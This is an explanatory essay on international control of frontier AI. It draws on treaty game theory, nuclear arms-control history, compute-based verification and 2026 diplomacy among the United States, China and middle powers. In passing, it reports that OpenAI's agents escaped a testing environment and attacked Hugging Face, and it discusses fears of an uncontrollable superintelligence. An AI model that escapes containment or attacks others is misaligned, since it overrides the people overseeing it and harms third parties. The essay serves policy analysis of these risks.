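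Members can also punish outsiders. In the example with 20 states and b = 1, a state saves 3.5 by staying out (c − b), so any penalty above 3.5 would make it join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade in the harmful chemicals with countries that stayed outside, and every country eventually joined. Such a penalty works only if enough important trading partners impose it, so each state still needs to expect others to join. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, also warned that powerful trade restrictions may not be credible, because they usually hurt the countries that impose them too.

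### When one defector is enough

In this model each state's restraint helps a little, whatever the others do. Yudkowsky instead fears that one uncontrollable system would kill everyone, no matter who built it. Suppose each state will lose X in a disaster unless every state capable of causing it refrains. If all the others refrain, a state loses c by refraining or X by racing, so it refrains as long as X is larger. If another state is racing, the disaster will happen anyway, and a state that refrains loses c as well as X. Universal restraint and universal racing are both equilibria, meaning that no state can do better by changing its own choice alone.

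Which outcome they reach depends on trust. If p is the chance that all the others will refrain, restraint is the better choice when p × X is greater than c. With c = 4.5 and X = 15, a state has to be more than 30% sure that all the others will refrain, which is a modest requirement when there is only one rival. With 19 rivals who decide independently, each has to be about 94% likely to refrain for the chance that they all do to exceed 30%. Verification helps by raising p, and so does keeping the number of capable states small.

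But this only matters if a government believes in the disaster. A government that puts X at 4 will race even if it trusts everyone completely, and one that expects to control superintelligence and profit from it may race too.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg tested how people behave when a group has to reach a threshold to avoid a disaster. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1 to contribute to the group. Every chip contributed paid each member €0.05. In the basic version, each member lost €15 unless the group contributed at least 150 chips. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

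A second set of groups did not know the size of the loss, which a spinning wheel set between €10 and €20 after they had contributed. A third set did not know the threshold, which the wheel set between 100 and 200 chips, and a fourth set knew neither.

| What the group knew | Average target proposed | Average contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 152 chips | 151 chips | 8 of 10 |
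| Threshold only | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was known, 98% of students gave at least what they had pledged, and each of the two failures was due to one person who gave far less. When the threshold was unknown, groups proposed higher targets and gave about half as much, and more than three-quarters of students broke their pledges.

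The prices explain the difference. With a known threshold of 150, a student who gave nothing would save €6 and lose more than €15. With an unknown threshold, once the group had bought its 100 cheap chips, each further chip cost €1 and lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point. Such a chip was worth €2 to the group but only about €0.20 to its buyer, including the €0.05 payment, so each student did better by leaving the €1 chips to others.

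The participants were students playing for small sums, with no way to punish anyone. Later experiments support the main result but qualify it. Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* found that groups could still succeed when the range of possible thresholds was narrow. A review of this research, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, adds that people cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none.

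The experiments suggest that states could agree to restrain AI even if they disagree about whether a catastrophe would be terrible or merely very bad. A more serious obstacle is that nobody yet knows how powerful a model has to be before it becomes dangerous. The comparison is limited because the students knew that the loss would be at least €10, whereas some governments doubt that advanced AI would cause a catastrophe at all.

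### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and offered, on certain conditions, to give them up. The first version of the offer came in March from a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power company. Its advisers, led by Oppenheimer, did not think inspections alone would stop states from cheating. They proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, leaving states with peaceful research and power stations. It would spread its plants among several countries so that no single state would be left with all of them if the system broke down.

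Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to negotiate at the UN, presented a tougher version in June. He told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Under his plan, no great power could veto the swift punishment of violators, and private companies would do much of the mining. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, and the United States would keep its bombs until the end. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with disarmament first. All states would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain.

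The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. One obstacle was the order of the steps. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to go ahead with the plan. The veto, which Baruch made his main issue, mattered much less, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the UN's voting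 rules were.

A second problem affects arms control in general. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers that state. For example, inspectors who could have reassured the Americans of Soviet compliance would also have learned where Soviet nuclear plants were, and therefore where to bomb.

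Neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted the agreement much, and by mid-1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. General Groves, who had run the American bomb project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile, and many American officials expected to keep their monopoly on the bomb for years. A government that expects to stay far ahead sees little harm in an arms race. The monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Stalin had been fully committed to building one since August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up.

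Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union might have reached an agreement if they had been equal in military power, or if Stalin had died in 1945. Nobody can test these guesses. The countries' failure to agree is good evidence that fear of a technology, which publics and many officials felt in 1946, does not produce a treaty when one side has the weapon and the other is trying to build it. But one failure is not enough to show that international control could never work.

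### The bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments then tried something less ambitious, founding the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, which could inspect nuclear plants but would not own them. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly over a dangerous technology.

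The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 divided states into two classes. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had already tested nuclear weapons and could keep them. All other members promised never to acquire any. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty came into force in 1970, and members made it permanent in 1995. By 2000 it had 187 members, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Grand Nuclear Bargain* (2000).

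The treaty has far more members than Barrett's formula would suggest, probably because most states gave up little by joining. A country that doesn't want a bomb loses almost nothing by promising not to build one, and it gains if its neighbours promise the same. In the model's terms, c was smaller than b for many members, so they had no reason to free ride. The treaty also required very little of the two strongest states, which kept enlarging their arsenals for years after signing it.

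Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have to declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the records with what they find, and use seals and cameras to detect changes between visits. They aim to notice in time if about 8 kilograms of plutonium goes missing, roughly enough for a first bomb. This works for declared material, but Iraq, a treaty member, ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors did not uncover until after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then drew up an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. The IAEA cannot punish anyone, so it reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the five recognised nuclear powers have vetoes.

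In 1974 India, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on what they would sell and on what terms. This became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It solved the problem that one exporter's refusal to sell achieves nothing if a competitor takes the order. But in 2008 the group exempted India from its main restriction at the request of the United States, which wanted closer ties with India. Barrett's doubt about the credibility of trade penalties was justified in this case, because India had become too valuable a partner to keep penalising.

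### Collusion and coercion

Some states wanted a bomb, and a bargain alone was not enough to stop them. In an earlier article, *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman argue that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to coerce these states. This was feasible only because most other states complied voluntarily. Each superpower also needed the other's help, since it would have been worse off if it disciplined its own allies while its rival armed others.

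In 1977, Soviet officials told the United States that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. American intelligence confirmed this, and Western governments pressed South Africa not to test. It did not test there, though it went on to build six bombs in secret.

The United States also pressured its allies, and in 1976 it made South Korea give up a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. *Strategies of Inhibition* (Gavin, 2015) describes a seventy-year policy, aimed at allies and enemies alike, that combined treaties, alliances, sanctions and sometimes preventive military action. The policy included promises of protection, because an ally that trusts the American arsenal has less need for nuclear weapons of its own.

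Scholars disagree about why the superpowers began to cooperate. Coe and Vaynman point to France and China, which became much less obedient allies once they had nuclear weapons. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti objects that the Soviet Union worried mainly about West Germany and the United States changed its policy when Soviet missiles made its own cities vulnerable. If Nuti is right, the two powers cooperated because they had become roughly equal and could each destroy the other, a reason to compromise that the United States did not have in 1946.

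Nine states have nuclear weapons, although more than thirty have explored building them. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of these weapons. The treaty's large membership is poor evidence for this, since the states least interested in a bomb had the most reason to join. Cases such as South Korea are more convincing, because its government had taken steps towards a weapon and stopped under pressure. Bell (2023) attributes the success of American non-proliferation policy to the country's military and economic power, and to agreement between its political parties, which made its threats and promises believable for decades. An AI treaty would lack that advantage if one president signed it and the next denounced it.

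### States that stayed out or left

India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and all three built nuclear weapons. France and China stayed out until 1992. South Africa joined in 1991, after dismantling its bombs. North Korea joined in 1985, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb in 2006. A member may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, so a state can gain nuclear knowledge as a member and then leave.

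Hold-outs did better when they could play two superpowers against each other. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, in *A subtle call to greatness*, find that pressure on them grew after the Cold War, when a state that resented American demands could no longer turn to the Soviet Union. The United States and China now lead in AI, so smaller countries may again be able to bargain with both. Cooperation among the nuclear powers has also weakened. In January 2026, Petrovics, in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, urged the United States to accept a Russian offer of a one-year extension to New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons.

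The NPT survived these failures because each new nuclear state made the world more dangerous without making other states' restraint pointless. Japan still had good reasons not to build a bomb after North Korea tested one. An agreement to prevent superintelligence could not allow as many exceptions if a single uncontrollable system would be enough to cause a disaster.

### What an AI agreement would have in common with nuclear control

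Frontier AI, like nuclear weapons, depends on something scarce. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and training a frontier model needs large numbers of advanced chips, which very few companies can make. Governments that controlled the chip supply could limit sales to buyers that accepted inspections, as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group do. They would have to act before more countries learned to make such chips, because threatening to withhold them would then lose its effect.

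An agreement to pause frontier AI would be harder to reach than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let the leading powers keep their weapons. A pause would have to bind the United States and China first. A treaty that stopped everyone else while those two carried on might suit both governments, but it would not satisfy the campaign group PauseAI. Restraint would also mean giving up more, since AI, unlike the bomb, already has everyday uses. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that once a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, extra warheads add little to its security, whereas more capable AI has no obvious point at which it stops being useful. A government may therefore find it harder to accept merely matching its rival in AI.

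Chinese AI companies trail American ones by much less than the Soviet nuclear programme trailed the American one in 1946. A freeze would therefore require either country to give up less than the Soviet Union would have given up under the Baruch Plan, though China might still see it as a way to preserve an American lead.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that arms control is easier to monitor when inspectors can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones, and that monitoring is less intrusive when the technology is not spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI does badly on both counts, since the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon and are in use almost everywhere. Ambiguity may, however, make it easier for governments to back down. *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Pauly, 2021) argues that states caught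 developing nuclear weapons give way more readily if they can deny breaking the rules. A government could similarly call a forbidden training run ordinary research and quietly end it.

### How states could verify an AI agreement

Inspectors need a limit they can measure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that approving or rejecting each model on evidence of its safety would be better, but concludes that the science of AI safety is not ready for this. It therefore uses a limit on the computing operations in pre-training, and it assumes that well-funded governments would try to cheat. Such a limit also gives negotiators a definite number to coordinate on, although where the danger begins remains uncertain.

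*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a state is using its declared computers as it claims, and that it has no undeclared ones. IAEA inspectors face the same two tasks with uranium, and they failed at the second in Iraq.

Inspectors could compare the work a data centre reports with the work it could have done. A centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of full speed, performs about 10^26 operations in 30 days, the size at which the FRONTIER Act would start to apply. If the operator can account for only 6 × 10^25, about 40% of the work is missing. Inspectors could also estimate the total independently from power meters. The operator would still have to show that the declared work was what it claimed, and inspectors could test this by repeating a sample on physically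 secured chips and checking that the results matched.

Those secured chips could also ease Coe and Vaynman's problem. An inspector who reads a company's training code learns how to build its model, whereas weighing uranium reveals little about bomb design. A secured chip could report only whether the results matched, without revealing the code. But both governments would have to trust the chip, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

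Finding hidden computers is harder. About 8,200 of the same chips could perform 10^26 operations if they ran for a year instead of a month. They would need roughly 10 megawatts, less than half the 25-megawatt limit that several American towns have set for data centres, so a satellite search for enormous buildings could miss them. Counting chips as they leave the factory and tracking where they go would be safer, but chips sold before the agreement would be harder to find. Whistleblowers and spies could help, as they have with secret nuclear programmes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends combining six layers of checks, some inside the chips and some outside them, so that a state would have to defeat several at once. Many of these tools do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested against a determined government.

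The limit would also need regular revision. Eight kilograms of plutonium will make roughly the same bomb in 2036 as in 2026, but AI developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of computing. A limit that is safe when governments sign the treaty could be too high a few years later, and they would have to agree each time to lower it.

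## Governments acting together on frontier AI

By early December 2026, no two governments had agreed to limit the computing power used to train AI models. The United States and China mostly dealt with each other and promised little more than to keep talking. A changing group of middle powers, states with economic and diplomatic weight that do not lead in frontier AI, asked for international rules that would cover both countries.

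### The call for control

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement, published in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The first 22 signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and South Africa. Singapore, Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates also signed, although The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* describes Singapore as the only Asian country involved.

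The leaders asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Most ambitiously, they asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

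The leaders' call is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the leaders did not create an agency, define the thresholds or set up compulsory testing. They also did not ask anyone to slow down. They addressed their request for mandatory tests to the companies rather than to their own parliaments, although a test is mandatory only if somebody can punish a company for skipping it. Tests before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment to carry it out.

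The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the statement, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). It remained open to other leaders. France soon launched a separate statement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists the six countries whose leaders signed the Paris Call on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had signed the first statement in September. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan, perhaps through confusion with Sakana AI, a Japanese company that signed.

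Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and seven smaller AI firms signed the Paris Call, but Google and Meta did not. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the firms promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The signatories also plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, so that outsiders can compare models.

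The promise to shut systems down goes further than anything in the September text, but each company would presumably decide for itself when a system had gone wrong. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the contents but that "it will never work" without regulators to follow up.

### The United Nations and the G20

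The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the September call on the day it appeared, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). He has little power to act on it. The General Assembly can only make recommendations on such matters. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

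On 23 September the Council heard from Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, which Altman's agents had attacked. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) summarises their requests as international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. A company could meet all of these while training models as fast as before. Amodei had proposed limits on speed in his essay eleven days earlier.

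Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wanted each country to act immediately on its own. He called for licences both to develop and to release AI systems, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to the most dangerous work, particularly on AI that improves itself. Countries would shut out any company that could not meet basic safety requirements.

The day before the Council met, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, had taken the same position in September 2025, when he told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Trump accepts voluntary promises from American companies, such as the White House accord, but not a foreign body that could check them.

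Before a G20 meeting in North Carolina in early September, a White House official said the administration would also ask the other members not to create any institutions to govern AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, considers this effective because Washington does not have to argue about particular rules if nobody has the authority to write them. The G20 normally adopts its declarations by consensus, so a host that objects to a sentence can usually keep it out. Canada intended to argue for public trust and safety alongside innovation. India was likely to seek a middle path, with more attention to poorer countries' access to computing power, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*.

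G20 leaders are due to meet on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami (Portfolio's *Nem hívja meg Amerika az IMF és a Világbank vezetőit* (2026)). The United States has excluded South Africa, which leaves Australia, Canada, Germany, Türkiye and the EU as the only G20 members attending that signed the September call. The summit is unlikely to create an international AI institution, because the United States opposes one. Britain takes over the presidency next year, but an official familiar with its plans told reporters that debt and international finance would be a main focus.

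### What the United States and China agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. At their September summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. Here "super intelligence" means AI in general.

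An incident channel could be useful even between governments that intend to keep racing each other on AI. If a swarm of American AI agents attacked a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether the US government had ordered it. A call from Washington might stop them retaliating. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, and went on building nuclear weapons. But the channel works only if officials know whom to call and what counts as an incident. The American and Chinese presidents had still not settled the details when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

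The two governments then gave different accounts of the Shenzhen meeting.

| Subject | China's official account | What US officials said |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's risks and keep it under human control | Trump said he and Xi would set "joint guardrails" |
| Military use | Not mentioned | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions |
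| Global rules | Not mentioned | Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" |

China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for human control of AI but records no agreement on it. It does record other agreements, including one to draw up an action plan for the relationship, so Xi's officials would probably also have listed any specific limits on AI that he had accepted. The account uses the words "artificial intelligence", although Trump says Xi likes Trump's own term for it.

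Trump announced the guardrails at a press conference the next day. He did not say what they would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He could accept a private bargain with Xi and still oppose global regulation, such as by a UN agency. But the guardrails would be a change for a president who had said that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China lead.

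Bessent described the military understanding in two ways in the same interview. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. The second version is much weaker, because it would allow a general to order an invasion and then let software choose every target.

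The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to decide faster than an enemy. He thinks commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations unless the limits are clear.

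Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower agreement in November 2024, that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had said so, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Neither side gave up much, because no leader wants a computer to start a nuclear war on its own. Both armies would give up more by agreeing to leave humans in charge of faster, smaller decisions, and an inspector could not easily tell whether an officer had thought about a target or just pressed a button.

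### Slowing AI and slowing a rival

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. The new rule is meant to stop Chinese companies using American chips in other countries' data centres. It requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

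Chip controls restrain a rival rather than AI itself. If American companies have 10 units of computing power and Chinese companies have 4, a rule that halves the Chinese amount lowers the world total from 14 to 12. The American lead grows from two and a half times to five times, and the largest American training run is no smaller than before. The rule greatly helps someone who fears Chinese power, but it does very little for someone who fears an uncontrollable system if the first such system is likely to be American.

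Arguably, the controls still help with safety, because a country that is far ahead can slow down without falling behind. Anthropic did something similar when it gave up part of its lead to hold back a model. This works only if the leader uses its lead to be more careful. Bessent instead said that American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

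The controls could also make a joint agreement harder to reach. In 2024 Xi complained to Biden about "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's slogan for its restrictions on technology. A Chinese official who has watched those restrictions tighten may well see a proposed freeze as another. Controls also give China a reason to make its own chips, and doing so would weaken any later inspection system that relied on there being only a few suppliers. Speaking about Chinese chips, Trump told reporters that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves". Bessent said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it may buy under licence because it is trying to develop its own supply, though he thought it was many years behind.

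But the chip export controls have given the United States something to trade. It could offer to sell China better chips in return for inspections of the data centres that use them. Trump said he wanted China to have only older chips, and did not link their sale to any limit on the AI models it trains.

### What middle powers can use

Middle powers can try to influence both leaders through their own markets. The EU can fine suppliers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking its AI Act, and can ultimately keep a model off its market. If the whole EU acted with the other signatories of the September call, the group would account for roughly a quarter of world output, nearly as much as the United States.

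Market access can secure cheap concessions more easily than expensive ones. An AI company that earned a quarter of its profits in the bloc would accept any condition that cost less than that, such as tests and incident reports. But it would refuse to stop training its next model if it expected the model to double its profits. An American company could also leave the bloc and would still be free to use its best models internally.

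The bloc would also hurt its own firms, which would have to manage without the best tools. Trump could retaliate with tariffs or by limiting the supply of computing power. He said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad and announced penalties for those that try. If he enforces this, middle powers will lose one way of regulating the companies, because they will have fewer data centres on their own territory to inspect.

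Some middle powers also control parts of the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and its machines depend on German mirrors. Taiwan makes most of those chips, South Korea makes most of the fast memory they need, and Japan supplies many of the chemicals and tools. The Netherlands and Germany signed the September call, but Taiwan, South Korea and Japan did not.

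The Dutch government has already used this power, stopping ASML from shipping its most advanced machines to China in 2019 under pressure from Washington. Cutting off chipmakers that supply American companies would be much harder, because ASML makes the machines' light sources in California, where the US government could stop their export, and the Netherlands relies on the United States for its defence. Machines that ASML has already delivered would also keep running for a while without its engineers.

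Sharing the work of testing is politically easier. Ministers who met on 12 November said in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* that their governments would explore exchanging knowledge of models' risks and methods for evaluating them. Britain had not signed the September call, so governments can evidently cooperate in some ways without joining the same declarations. Norway would benefit from British expertise that it would need years to build itself. But testers still depend on companies for access, and the statement also covers plans to develop military AI together.

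Middle powers can also do things that the United States and China would not trust each other to do. In 1976 Sweden proposed an international group of seismologists to study how to detect nuclear explosions. Their work later contributed to the monitoring system for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. A neutral country could similarly build or examine the secured chips that inspectors would need to check AI training. This work needs skill and a reputation for fairness more than economic power, and countries can start it before the United States and China are ready to agree.

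Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers had to act together because "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". This is hard for his own government, which signed both the September and November statements but also announced a C$1.6 billion investment in Cohere, a Canadian AI company that signed the Paris Call. Owning part of the industry gives a government a reason to regulate it less strictly.

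### Treaties without the leading powers

Middle powers have made weapons treaties without the strongest states before. The best-known is the ban on landmines. A handful of charities founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, but UN negotiators worked by consensus and could agree only on weak limits. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments by inviting them to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it.

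The Ottawa treaty achieved a good deal without the United States, Russia or China. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, though clearance work and the end of several wars also contributed. The United States, which had hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991, continued to avoid them for many years without joining. Mines suited a treaty without the major powers because many small countries had them, no army depended on them to win wars, and each mine a member destroyed could no longer injure anyone, regardless of what non-members did.

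The treaty did less well when members felt threatened. In 2024 the United States agreed to send Ukraine anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. Finland helped to launch the AI call eight months after leaving, so it knows from experience that a government may stop keeping a promise if a dangerous neighbour has not made the same one.

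The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a less encouraging example. In July 2017, 122 states voted for it, only the Netherlands voted against, and Singapore abstained. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks, and none has given up a warhead because of the treaty. Supporters say it makes nuclear weapons less respectable and has persuaded some banks and pension funds to stop investing in companies that make them. That may matter over decades. But so far the treaty mainly binds countries that did not have nuclear weapons and were not seeking them.

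The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of nongovernmental organisations launched in 2013, wants a treaty on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, but the forum works by consensus, so any military power can block a text. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks. Despite this support, and although UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a treaty by 2026, ministers and UN officials were still calling on states in September 2026 to begin negotiations at a conference that November.

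Campaigners could copy Axworthy and take the talks on autonomous weapons elsewhere. They would gain a stronger text but lose the countries that build the most advanced weapons. The governments behind the September call face the same choice, but the landmine precedent applies only to some of their aims. A treaty among middle powers could usefully ban the use of AI to choose human targets, or for police surveillance in its members' territory, since each country that complied would spare some people harm. It could not by itself prevent superintelligence, because almost all the companies that might build it are in countries that would not sign.

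### ControlAI and the legislators

Governments also answer to legislators, and ControlAI has tried to persuade them one at a time. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), Leticia García Martínez describes briefing members of the British parliament and the devolved legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025, and finding that very few were up to date on AI. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians, including a former defence secretary, had supported the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

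This costs much less than an election campaign, and a legislator who has signed is easier to approach again. A backbencher can also raise an unfamiliar danger without having to write the policy to deal with it. But the 100 supporters are fewer than one in ten members of the two houses at Westminster, and many are peers, who do not face voters. Their support was not enough to get Britain to sign the September call, even though the call had no legal force. New Zealand's ban on nuclear ships went further because the governing party had promised it at an election.

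### A treaty that the leaders sign first

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 computing operations and monitors those between 10^22 and 10^24. The threshold for the ban is a hundredth of the size at which the FRONTIER Act would start to apply. People could keep using existing models, but research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating on the treaty easier would become illegal.

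The draft would also require owners to place any cluster larger than about 16 advanced chips in a monitored facility. This threshold is meant to make it hard to break the limit on training in secret. Sixteen chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of full speed, would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. To go faster, a cheat would have to hide many such clusters.

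The obvious objection is that neither Trump nor Xi has offered anything like this. The institute's researchers accept that the political will does not yet exist, and say the draft is meant to give governments and other researchers something to work from. Their answer is reasonable, because officials who suddenly wanted an agreement after a disaster would have little time to write one, but it leaves open how campaigners could create the political will.

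The ban on research is a more serious problem. Inspectors can count chips, but they cannot easily detect a better training method, which may be a few pages of mathematics. Governments would have to watch researchers, restrict what they publish and decide which ideas are dangerous. Supporters can cite the secrecy of nuclear weapon designs as a precedent, but AI research is far more widespread than bomb design ever was. A dictatorship would also welcome an international justification for monitoring its scientists. Without the ban, though, better methods would steadily make the computing limit less useful.

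### A bloc that controls access

Middle powers could instead start without the leaders and make joining them worthwhile. They would agree on one set of conditions for frontier AI companies, covering all their training and internal use as well as the products they sell. Only companies that accepted inspections could sell in member countries, and chipmakers that supplied a company that refused would lose access to members' machines and parts. As the bloc grew, staying outside would cost more.

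The economist William Nordhaus proposed something similar for climate change in 2015. Members of his "climate club" would cut their emissions and put a tariff on goods from non-members. In his model, many countries joined even when the tariff was modest, because they lost more by paying it than by cutting emissions. Excluding unsafe companies from national markets, as Aguirre demands, would be one part of such a system for AI.

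Nordhaus's club works best if the largest economies belong to it, but this one would start without the two largest. The United States could threaten each member separately, starting with those that depend most on American protection or cloud services. The companies would also have a reason to wait for a small bloc to collapse. Its supporters could reply that they should begin with terms the companies have already partly accepted, such as the tests and incident reports in the Paris Call, and add stricter ones as more countries join.

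That version seems the most practical, but it might never lead to restraint. Each new demand would burden the companies more and so be more likely to make them leave. Meanwhile, businesses in member countries would come to rely more on the products. The bloc could still be useful for the information it would produce about what the companies are training.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

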